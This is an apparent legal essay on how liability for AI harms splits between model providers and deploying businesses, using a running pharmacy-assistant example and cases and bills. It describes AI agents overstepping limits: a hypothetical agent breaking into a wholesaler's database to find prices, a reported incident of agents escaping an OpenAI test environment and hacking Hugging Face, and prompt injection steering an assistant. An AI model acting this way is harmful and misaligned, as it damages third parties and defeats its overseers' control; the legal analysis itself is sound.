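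The accident in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001) illustrates what the rule protects. Davis worked on a line of metal presses in a microwave oven factory. He reached into a press to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and Davis lost three fingers and half a thumb. The press had an infrared beam across its front that was designed to stop the line when anything crossed it. But the factory's layout, which another company had drawn to the factory's specifications, put a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the beam switched off. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. The appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court what state law was, and the Tennessee court adopted section 5.

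If Komatsu were liable for every production line containing one of its presses, it would need experts to check layouts it had no part in designing. The companies that designed those layouts would already have done that work.

A component maker participates substantially if, for example, it designs a part specially for the finished product, helps change the product so that the part fits, or plays a large role in choosing the part. Building a part to the buyer's specifications isn't enough, and neither is giving technical advice about the part.

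In Failure B, the pharmacy connected the model to old leaflets and dropped the pharmacist's check. The model repeated the leaflet accurately. This closely resembles the factory case, so the provider should owe nothing under this rule.

Liability for Failure A depends on whether a new version that gives wrong dose limits is itself defective. The provider's best argument is that a general-purpose model is more like a raw material, such as sand, than a machine, such as a press. Under the Restatement, sand can be contaminated but can't have a defective design, so a quarry isn't liable when a builder chooses the wrong sand for his concrete. A component seller also has no duty to warn a sophisticated buyer that the component is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose. A provider would say that answering dosage questions is such a purpose.

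But a model, unlike sand, is designed by its provider, which chooses how to train and test it. The old version also answered the same questions correctly, so it is hard to argue that the pharmacy chose an unsuitable model. And the reason for protecting suppliers applies to only part of what a provider does. Reviewing the applications of 50,000 business customers at €2,000 each would cost a provider €100 million and mostly repeat the customers' own work, but one round of tests on the model could find a fault that affects all of them. It would make sense for courts to treat such a fault as a defect in the component, and to hold a customer responsible when the model is a poor fit for that customer's purpose.

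In failure C, both companies could be liable, much as under the EU directive. The provider could be liable for supplying a model that follows instructions planted in the text it reads, and the pharmacy for letting the assistant read untrusted pages.

Selling API access with ordinary documentation is unlikely to count as substantial participation, but sending engineers to write the assistant's instructions and choose its data sources might. This gives a cautious provider a reason not to send engineers, even though they might have noticed that the leaflets were out of date. The exemption for technical advice only partly solves this problem, because good engineers will often do more than advise.

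The rule also gives less protection to a provider whose customer uses the model directly. In *Ramos v. Brenntag*, a worker said he was hurt while processing raw materials, and the suppliers invoked the rule. Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast June 23, 2016* (2016) reports that the California Supreme Court refused to apply it because the materials themselves had allegedly caused the injury when used as the suppliers intended, not as part of a different finished product. Similarly, if a pharmacist asks a general chatbot about a dose and passes on the answer, the model is not a component of a finished product.

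All of this assumes that a model is a product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The patient would also face a 1991 decision in which a federal appeals court, partly out of concern for free speech, held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia wasn't liable to readers who had trusted it and eaten poisonous mushrooms. A provider would cite that decision, much as Wagner cites the horseradish case in Europe. The patient could answer that the publisher only printed someone else's book, while a model composes its own answer when asked.

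### Trusting the customer to pass on a warning

A supplier can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. It usually has no contact with the people who use the finished product, so courts sometimes let it rely on its customer to warn them. Lawyers call this the sophisticated intermediary defence.

The California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) sets out the defence in detail. Special Electric had brokered sales of an especially toxic kind of asbestos to Johns-Manville, which made pipes and probably knew more about asbestos than any other American company. William Webb handled the pipes in a warehouse in the 1970s. Nobody told him the dust could cause cancer, and in 2011 doctors diagnosed him with a fatal cancer. A jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and the rest on others. The trial judge threw out the verdict against Special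 Electric because Johns-Manville already knew the danger.

The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to do so. A supplier can satisfy its duty by warning its customer, or by selling to one it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. But it must also have actually and reasonably relied on the customer to warn others. The supplier has to prove all this. The court should consider how serious the risk is, how likely the customer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned users directly.

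Model providers seem to have a strong defence, because Anthropic requires its customers to warn users to check facts, and the pharmacy's own duty to warn its shoppers makes it more reasonable for a provider to rely on the pharmacy to do so. The defence is much weaker for failure A. The pharmacy needed to know that the new version was giving wrong limits for painkillers, and "Output may be inaccurate" is only a general warning. Pharmacists are experts in medicines, but that doesn't mean they know how a model changed in last week's update.

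A provider that never tested the new version can't simply plead ignorance, because in California the duty covers dangers a supplier could have known about as well as those it did know about. A provider that wants the defence therefore has a reason to look for specific faults and report them to its customers. This makes the defence more useful to the pharmacy than the EU AI Act's documentation duty, which a provider can meet without testing the model on dosage questions.

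For failure C, the provider could more plausibly argue that its customer should have known the danger, since prompt injection is well known among software developers. That argument is stronger against a chain with its own developers than against a single shop that set up its assistant over a weekend.

The third factor also works against the provider, because its model generates every answer and could add a warning to any answer about a medicine. A company that ships sulphuric acid in tank trucks, by contrast, can't label the drain cleaner that someone else makes from it. But the pharmacy's software might remove the model's warning, and the pharmacy may want it removed because it makes the assistant look less useful. The California Supreme Court regards such commercial motives as a reason to doubt that a customer will pass on a warning.

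The defence applies only to claims about missing warnings. If the model is defective for some other reason, a provider that has warned the pharmacy can still be liable.

### What courts have decided about AI so far

Courts have rarely heard cases in which a model's provider and a separate business that deployed it were both parties, so the best-known decisions offer less guidance on dividing a loss between them than headlines suggest.

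| Decision | Who made the system and who used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024) | The airline used it; no supplier took part in the case | The airline lost and had to pay |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (United States, 2024 and 2025) | Separate companies: Workday made it and employers used it | The court let the claims proceed, without deciding whether the software discriminates |
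| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (United States, 2025) | Character Technologies did both; Google, a separate company, allegedly contributed technology | The court let most claims proceed; the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Ruling on Google's AI search summaries (Germany, June 2026) | Google did both | Google lost |

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's rules didn't allow that, and it refused to pay. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and ruled that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

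Schneier, a security expert, sees the case as a potential precedent for a duty of care on companies that use chatbots. The precedent is weak because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. But the reasoning is hard to fault, and it would make the pharmacy liable to a customer no matter who built the model. The reasoning doesn't help decide what the pharmacy can recover from its provider.

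In the German case, which also concerned a company's own words, Google argued that people can check its AI summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. A pharmacy that puts "please check this answer" under each dose it recommends could expect a court to respond similarly. Schneier wrote later that month as if a higher court might still overturn the ruling.

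If the ruling stands, it would put pressure on Google to make fewer mistakes in its search summaries. Schneier multiplies an error rate of about 10% by five trillion searches a year and gets 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That estimate is too high, because not every search produces a summary, but even a hundredth of it would be five billion wrong summaries a year. Google both trains the model and publishes the summaries, so the ruling put the loss on the only company in the chain. It does not settle what a German court would do if a newspaper had bought the summaries from Google.

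In *Mobley v. Workday*, the software's maker and its users were separate companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that screened applicants with Workday's software. He was rejected every time, once within an hour in the middle of the night. He sued Workday rather than the employers. American discrimination laws also apply to an employer's agents, and in July 2024 a federal judge in California held that Workday could be one because the employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action for applicants aged forty and over.

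This lets an injured outsider sue the company that supplied the software, not just the deployer. But it applies narrowly, because it depends on the wording of the discrimination laws and on the supplier having taken over a decision that was the employer's to make. A general-purpose model provider further up the chain could argue that no employer delegated anything to it. No comparable statute makes a pharmacy's software supplier its agent for giving out doses.

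### Google as the maker of a component

Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. She sued that company and Google. Her claim against Google brought an American court closer to applying the component rule to a language model than any other claim in these four cases.

Two former Google engineers founded Character Technologies, and Google later licensed its technology and hired back key staff, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. The plaintiff, Garcia, alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google replied that the complaint identified no Google component in the app and no help from Google in integrating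 one, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*.

In May 2025 the judge let the component claim proceed. She pointed to allegations that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and given the start-up access to its cloud infrastructure. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as calling this a "considerable level of involvement". ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* reported that Google said it strongly disagreed and had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

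At that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, and the case settled before a jury could test them. The facts are also unusual, because few model providers once employed their customers' founders, and the pharmacy's provider almost certainly didn't. The other half of the rule looks more promising against an ordinary provider. Its model is undisputedly part of the assistant, so the patient would only have to show that the model was defective.

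The judge also held that the app could be a product, but only for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas and expressions in it, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. A missing age check is plainly a defect in the app. A wrong dose could count as either a defect or expression. It is text, but the patient isn't complaining about an idea, and a provider can reduce wrong doses by testing, much as a manufacturer would.

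### Inferring carelessness from what the model did

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks negligence is a better foundation for AI liability than product law or strict liability. A company can be negligent in nearly everything it does with a model, including testing it internally, storing it so badly that someone steals it, or giving it away, whereas product law mostly covers things that companies sell or distribute. Strict liability doesn't account for a model's benefits to people who don't pay for it, so it could lead a provider to withhold useful abilities.

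It makes more sense to ask whether a company was careless than whether its model was. Some scholars would instead hold companies responsible for a model's "torts", as employers are for those of their staff. Ramakrishnan has a good counterexample, in which a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made this up, a court might call the model negligent. If it took the answer from a bad database that its developer had connected, the model arguably behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape this kind of liability despite having supplied the database. In failure B, the pharmacy would escape.

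Negligence is hard to prove. A patient knows what the assistant answered but not how the provider tested it, and many of the experts who could explain the tests have friends at the companies concerned or own shares in them. Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction alone should be enough to get the case to a jury. The jury could then find the developer careless without further evidence, but wouldn't have to. A stricter version would make the developer prove that it had taken care.

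Courts already allow similar inferences. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the passer-by doesn't have to prove who pushed it, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows when people are careful. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a model's malfunction as either behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, such as encouraging a user's suicide, or behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. A wrong dose would have to qualify under the second definition, since a human who gives one by mistake usually commits neither a crime nor an intentional wrong.

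Inferring carelessness from the accident itself is less reliable for models than for falling barrels, because models also go wrong when people are careful. Suppose that one provider in twenty is careless, that all providers have equally many users, and that a careless provider's model gives dangerous answers ten times as often as a careful one's. Of every 29 dangerous answers, 10 would come from careless providers and 19 from careful ones. A jury that inferred carelessness from the answer alone would be wrong about two times in three, and would in practice be imposing strict liability.

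With a ratio of a hundred to one, however, about 84% of the dangerous answers would come from careless providers, so the inference would usually be right. The proposal therefore works best for behaviour so extreme that careful testing nearly always prevents it, which is mostly what Ramakrishnan has in mind. It suits a version that gets the maximum dose of a common painkiller wrong every time, but is poorly suited to a slightly wrong dose of an obscure drug. A careful provider could also produce its test records, which the patient would otherwise struggle to get.

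A malfunction also doesn't show which company was careless, because the patient sees the same wrong number in all three failures. If courts applied the inference only to the provider, the provider would have to defend itself in failure B over leaflets it had never seen. Courts could instead apply it to both companies and let each try to clear itself. The California Supreme Court did something like this in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't tell which of the staff had caused it. The pharmacy has its logs and the provider has the old model version, so together they can usually work out what happened.

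Making claims easier to win should give providers more reason to test. But Ramakrishnan admits that any liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate harm they may have caused, and does little to deter harm large enough to bankrupt the company. The article therefore concludes that the United States urgently needs regulators who can check on developers before anything goes wrong.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

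In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and spent about two and a half days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models could hack and deliberately removed safeguards while experimenting with them. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. According to the complaint, the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing.

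California makes two legal claims against OpenAI. One is that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers the public at large. The other is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tests its models. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and it wants the company to give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It is also seeking the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

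The size of the penalties will depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of eighty incidents once, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million people who had read a misleading statement, the penalties would come to $2.5 billion.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says that since the attack it has published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for disclosing such behaviour. The state's allegations are still unproven. But OpenAI didn't address whether it should have foreseen the attack, and a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. Showing that its precautions were as good as its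 rivals' would help OpenAI more, since common practice is some evidence of reasonable care.

OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and designed the tests, so there was no customer to share the blame. The court could decide whether a company that runs a model without its usual safeguards should expect it to attack strangers, and whether such testing is a public nuisance. It can't decide in this case who pays when a pharmacy gives an agent a harmless task and the agent breaks into a wholesaler's computers. It also won't settle what counts as negligence, because the state hasn't brought a negligence claim.

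The lawsuit may still affect deployers indirectly. If the court finds that the attack was foreseeable in July 2026, a business that gives a similar agent unrestricted internet access in 2027 will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI's records, if the state obtains them, could also show which precautions work, and deployers would then have less excuse for ignoring them.

### Acts that nobody intended

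The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules for AI. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful companies have to be. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, points out that nobody may be liable when an AI does something that would be a crime for a human. In such cases, the victim may have nobody to sue successfully under existing law.

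Suppose the pharmacy tells an agent to buy a scarce antibiotic as cheaply as possible. The agent breaks into a wholesaler's database to find the lowest price the wholesaler will accept. It damages nothing, but the wholesaler spends €40,000 investigating the break-in and securing its systems. A human who did this would probably have committed a crime, and the wholesaler could sue them. But neither the pharmacy nor the provider intended a break-in, and the agent isn't a legal person, so nobody has the guilty state of mind that the crime requires.

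The wholesaler could try suing for negligence instead. But American negligence law mostly protects against physical injury and property damage, and generally doesn't cover purely financial loss to a stranger. Ramakrishnan uses a very similar example of a database intrusion and calls such gaps "remedial black holes". A shopper defrauded by an agent, or a suspected shoplifter whom an agent wrongly locks inside a store, can also be left without a remedy, even if the agent's developer was careless.

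The proposed solution is a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that commit wrongs, limited to behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. A general duty to avoid causing financial loss would go too far, because a provider could then owe money to every shop that lost customers to a better chatbot. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is more closely connected to the wrong than a teacher whose former student turns to fraud, because the developer made the agent and its tendencies.

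Schneier would instead hold the deployer liable. On this view, an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, just as a human employee would, and a business shouldn't be able to save on wages and also escape liability. The pharmacy would then have to pay the wholesaler, because the agent broke in while doing its assigned job. This approach works less well when the agent does something unrelated to its task, since employers generally aren't liable for what staff do entirely outside their work. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an agent that is sent to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger over something else.

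Both companies could have prevented the break-in. The pharmacy could have limited the agent to approved wholesalers and their official ordering pages, probably in an afternoon. The provider could have tested whether the agent hacks around obstacles, and Gray Swan's scores suggest that some agents are far more likely to cheat than others.

The two proposals would work better together than alone. The provider would pay for a break-in that reasonable testing would have prevented, and the pharmacy would pay for the rest. Shavell showed that this arrangement could make both sides careful. The wholesaler would have someone to sue in either case, as long as courts didn't excuse the pharmacy whenever its agent strayed from the task.

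## American statutes and bills that assign liability by role

A legislature can specify what a model's developer (the usual American word for its provider) and its deployer each owe an injured person, rather than wait for courts to adapt rules made for metal presses and asbestos. California has a short law of this kind in force, and Colorado's takes effect in January 2027. Congress has only proposals, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

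### Four ways to sue a developer

The AI LEAD Act is the most detailed federal bill on who pays. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Section 101 of the US Senate text gives an injured person four ways to win against a developer:

- The developer was careless in designing the product.
- The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
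- The product didn't live up to an express warranty, such as a written promise of accuracy.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, however careful the developer had been.

In failure A, where a new model version gives wrong dose limits, a warranty claim is little use to the patient because providers decline to promise accuracy. For a failure-to-warn claim, she has to prove that the provider knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. For a claim of careless design, she has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". Identifying an alternative is often the hardest part of an American product case, but here she can point to the old version, which answered the same questions correctly. In failure C, the planted instruction, she could point to rival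 models that resist such attacks far better.

A strict liability claim looks even easier to prove. The bill ties the alternative-design requirement to claims for careless design, so a patient who relies on strict liability apparently doesn't have to prove carelessness or a better design. A court may well decide that the senators didn't intend this. Bexis (2025), on a blog about drug and medical device lawsuits, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, such as one cracked bottle in a good batch. The omission matters less for software, because customers on the same version generally get the same product.

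Bexis also objects to basing a federal law on findings that seem to refer to chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. This is a fair criticism of the findings, but legislators can assign liability before a court has ruled.

The bill covers more kinds of harm than the EU directive, including financial and reputational injury. It would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterwards. This would help people already injured, but it can't deter conduct that has already happened.

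The bill's wording suits a product sold once better than a model offered through an API. It requires that the defect existed and the alternative design was available at the time of "sale or distribution". A provider could argue that it sold the pharmacy access months before the new version came out. A court should treat each version as a new distribution, but the bill, unlike the EU directive, doesn't expressly address updates.

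The bill also seems not to let companies sue. The heading of section 101 mentions harm to businesses, yet section 301 lets only individuals and attorneys general sue. The wholesaler whose database an agent broke into suffered a financial injury, but it is a company, so on a literal reading it has no claim of its own.

### When the deployer drops out, and when it stands in

The pharmacy chain in the running example wrote its own assistant, which makes it a developer too. A court would be unlikely to dismiss it from a case about its own product. The bill's special rules for deployers matter more to the second pharmacy, which bought a finished assistant from a vendor and kept the vendor's name on it.

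Suppose that assistant is defective and an injured customer sues both companies for €1,000,000. Under section 302, the court must dismiss the pharmacy at the pharmacy's request if the vendor is a party to the case and can pay any likely judgment. The pharmacy remains a defendant only if it is liable under section 102, which covers deployers that substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it.

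If the vendor is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the pharmacy may have to pay the whole €1,000,000 in its place. The pharmacy can then seek indemnification from the vendor, including for its legal costs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes the same sequence. The right to indemnification isn't worth much, because it arises only when the vendor is hard to sue or has no money. It would help most against a solvent foreign vendor, if the pharmacy is willing to pursue the claim abroad.

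Making deployers stand in for developers that American courts cannot reach gives them a good reason to choose their suppliers carefully. A pharmacy that saves €10,000 a year by using an assistant from such a developer also takes on the developer's liability. The bill makes such cases less common by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits.

When both companies are at fault, the bill makes each of them "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of the harm it caused. This wording combines two conflicting rules, and courts would have to choose between them. If the vendor caused 70% of the customer's €1,000,000 loss and the pharmacy 30%, ordinary joint and several liability would let her collect the full amount from either company. Limiting each company to its own portion, which lawyers call several liability, would let her collect only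 €700,000 from the vendor and €300,000 from the pharmacy.

### The gap for careless deployers

In failure B, the pharmacy chain connects outdated leaflets and stops having a pharmacist check the answers. The Act would cover the chain, at least for the leaflets, because the chain designed the assistant and choosing the documents behind the answers is arguably part of the design. Dropping the pharmacist is harder to bring under the Act, because it changes how the chain runs the assistant, not the assistant itself.

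The second pharmacy would probably escape liability. If the vendor's assistant is meant to read a customer's own leaflets, connecting old ones is careless but not a substantial modification or an intentional misuse. Removing the pharmacist was deliberate, so it might count as misuse if the vendor's documents make a pharmacist's check part of the intended use. If they don't mention one, the pharmacy is not liable.

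The patient sues both companies under the Act, and the court dismisses the pharmacy because the vendor is present and solvent. The vendor then wins by showing that its assistant accurately repeated the leaflet. The pharmacy's dismissal stands even though the vendor was not liable, so the patient recovers nothing under the Act from either company.

Many American states have a similar rule that releases a retailer from a product liability case if the manufacturer can be sued and can pay, though typically not if the retailer was itself negligent. The AI LEAD Act has no such exception for negligence, and adding one to section 102 would take one line.

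Without it, the patient has to rely on state negligence law. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and lets states keep stronger protections that fit its principles. The pharmacy could argue that a state negligence verdict would conflict with its right to be dismissed. This argument looks weak, because the bill shields a deployer that licensed the product from liability only for a violation of section 101, and only when the claim rests solely on owning or using the product.

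She should probably bring the negligence claim in a separate state case. The bill defines a liability action as one brought under section 301 "based on any theory", so a court might dismiss the pharmacy from a combined federal lawsuit. Two cases cost more than one, and each defendant can blame the company that isn't a party to the case. In the worst outcome, the jury in the vendor's case blames the pharmacy, the jury in the pharmacy's case blames the vendor, and she loses both.

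### What would happen to the standard contracts

Section 201 would make some terms that providers now impose on their customers unenforceable. A developer's contract with a deployer couldn't waive any right, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that the product causes.

A cap of €60,000 on a loss of €1,000,000 could well be an unreasonable limit, though the provider would argue that a low price justifies a low cap. The ban on ruling out a forum should also cover compulsory arbitration, because an arbitration clause keeps disputes out of court. OpenAI and Anthropic both use such clauses, so this change would finally produce public rulings on which party pays for which losses.

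A bigger problem is that the bill doesn't mention clauses requiring the customer to indemnify the developer. A customer such as a pharmacy could argue that such a clause waives its own right to indemnification from the developer, but only deployers held liable in the developer's place have that right. If the clause is enforceable, the developer could be strictly liable under the bill and still pass the whole cost to its customer. Colorado's law expressly addresses indemnities, and a federal bill could copy that provision.

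Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act closely follows the AI LEAD Act on liability, so it probably shares these gaps. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the same claims against developers, the same two grounds for treating a deployer as a developer and the same limit on contract terms. Blackburn released the nearly 300-page draft on 18 March 2026 but had not formally introduced it by 20 March, when the summary appeared.

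The draft adds a duty of care for chatbots, and a breach would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act. Private citizens can't sue under that Act, so the regulator could enforce the duty, but the patient would get no money from it. The draft also preserves general state law, including common-law negligence.

### Developers liable despite taking care

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is simpler and harsher on developers. Trahan published it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability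 push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This spares victims from proving what happened inside the developer's testing department. The draft is aimed at AI agents, so it would fit the case of the wholesaler with the hacked database better than that of a patient whose assistant only answered a question. A deployer that owes nothing may skip its own precautions, as in the earlier two-party calculation. To keep deployers careful, either the victim, under state law, or the developer, after paying damages, must still be able to sue a careless one.

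The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published two model bills in July 2026. A model bill has no legal force until a legislature adopts it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable, without proof of a defect, when a frontier model causes any of the following in one event or over any twelve months:

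- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The measure covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model in the earlier fine-tuning example used about 3 × 10²⁵, so it would not be covered. Deployers, integrators and end users are exempt from the new liability, and contracts that require others to indemnify the developer are void. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims can recover their full damages from any one of them.

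One overdose is far below the threshold, but failure A might reach it. If a new version seriously injures a thousand pharmacy customers, the provider is strictly liable to all of them. If it injures only 400, the provider owes nothing under this bill, although ordinary negligence and product claims remain. The sharp cut-off is unfair to the 400, but it distorts incentives less than it seems to. When a provider decides whether to test a version, it doesn't know how many people a mistake would hurt, so it has to consider the chance of strict liability.

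The Institute argues that frontier development should be treated like blasting and storing explosives, for which American courts already impose strict liability because the danger remains even when people are careful. The comparison works for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is less convincing for wrong doses, which careful testing can mostly prevent. The provisions on open models are also demanding, because a developer that publishes its weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any modified copy, even though it can't recall those copies.

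The second model bill treats frontier models as products and handles the pharmacy case better. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), developers, distributors and deployers can all be jointly and severally liable, and each company's final share depends on its actual contribution to the harm. The bill voids contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability to others. The developer remains the model's manufacturer unless a third party substantially and unforeseeably alters the model. The bill has no dismissal rule like the AI LEAD Act's, which could release the careless pharmacy from the case and leave the patient with nothing.

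### Agents that hack

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, and set separate tests for the two roles. The current law generally requires intent, which may be missing when an AI agent breaks into a system on its own.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a bill from US senators on liability for AI agents. An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

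Before the announcement, Hawley described the plan in terms of reckless design and reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and ignoring it, which is much harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards. For developers, Stanciuc's description matches the test that is easier to prove. The choice between the two matters a lot because the bill can send people to prison, as Murphy stressed, and criminal law rarely punishes ordinary carelessness.

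The pharmacy that told its agent to buy an antibiotic cheaply would owe nothing under this bill, because it didn't know the agent would break into the wholesaler's database. The provider would be liable if it had released a model capable of hacking without reasonable safeguards. If its safeguards were reasonable, the wholesaler would again have nobody to sue under the hacking law. The test for operators is therefore too lenient on a business that gives an agent unrestricted internet access without thinking about it. Adding "should have known" to that test as well would make the pharmacy consider restricting its agent to approved suppliers.

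The senators had probably not introduced the bill by 2 October. Hawley's release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, only announces it, and LaCasse wrote a day later, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, that they planned to introduce it. However, Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

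Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee that the common law is flexible enough to handle much of this. LaCasse reports that Ohm nevertheless proposed a private right to sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by AI agents, and strict liability for both when such an attack leads to death or serious physical injury. Making both strictly liable would leave someone to pay in every such case, but it wouldn't settle how they should share the loss.

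### Protection in return for disclosure

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls ordinary liability a stick and immunity in exchange for audits or disclosure a carrot. The immunity is meant to encourage companies to be more open about their problems.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, is the main federal example. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors that occur when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the developer's tool to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model's design and testing, and tell professionals about its known limits and failures. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, according to NBC News. Lummis's office argued that current rules expose developers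 to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their tools.

A shopper who asks the medicines assistant about a painkiller isn't a professional, so the bill wouldn't protect the provider from her claim. If a pharmacist asks the assistant and passes on the answer, the bill puts the loss on the pharmacist. That is the right result when the pharmacist should have spotted the error, such as advice to take forty tablets a day.

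The bill works much less well when the error looks plausible. If a new version slightly overstates the limit for an unfamiliar drug, the provider is immune unless it was reckless, and the pharmacist isn't negligent if any careful colleague would have accepted the answer. The patient then bears the loss. The bill also gives the developer 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant failure, and a patient can be hurt before the update.

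Disclosure is still useful, but immunity is a large concession to make in return for it. Under the bill, a developer could document a weakness honestly, leave it unrepaired and keep its protection, so it would benefit about as much from describing a fault as from fixing it. A law can require disclosure, as the EU does, without changing the liability rules.

The American Medical Association wants nearly the opposite result, with doctors protected when they use a tool as intended. If Congress adopted both sets of protections, more injured patients would go without compensation.

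### What the states have enacted

Colorado's law on automated decisions, described earlier, is the clearest enacted example of liability by role. It differs from the AI LEAD Act mainly in how it treats a careless deployer. Suppose a pharmacy chain screens job applicants with software that its developer trained on biased records, and the chain worsens the bias by giving the software a list of past employees who were nearly all men. A rejected applicant wins $100,000 for discrimination. If the court finds the developer 60% to blame and the chain 40%, the developer owes $60,000 and the chain owes $40,000 under the law's rule on dividing fault.

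A court does not dismiss one company from a case just because the other is solvent, and an indemnity agreement generally cannot shift the developer's $60,000 to the chain. The developer isn't liable for uses it never intended, which gives it a reason to define the intended use narrowly and gives deployers a reason to read the definition.

Colorado's law does not cover physical injury, so it would not help the patient with liver damage. Extending its rule to physical injury would be simple to draft and would suit failures A and B well, because one company bears most of the fault in each.

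California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, does much less but applies to nearly every kind of harm. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which rules out the argument Air Canada tried with its chatbot. Defendants keep their other defences, including that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was at fault, so the provider and the pharmacy can still blame each other.

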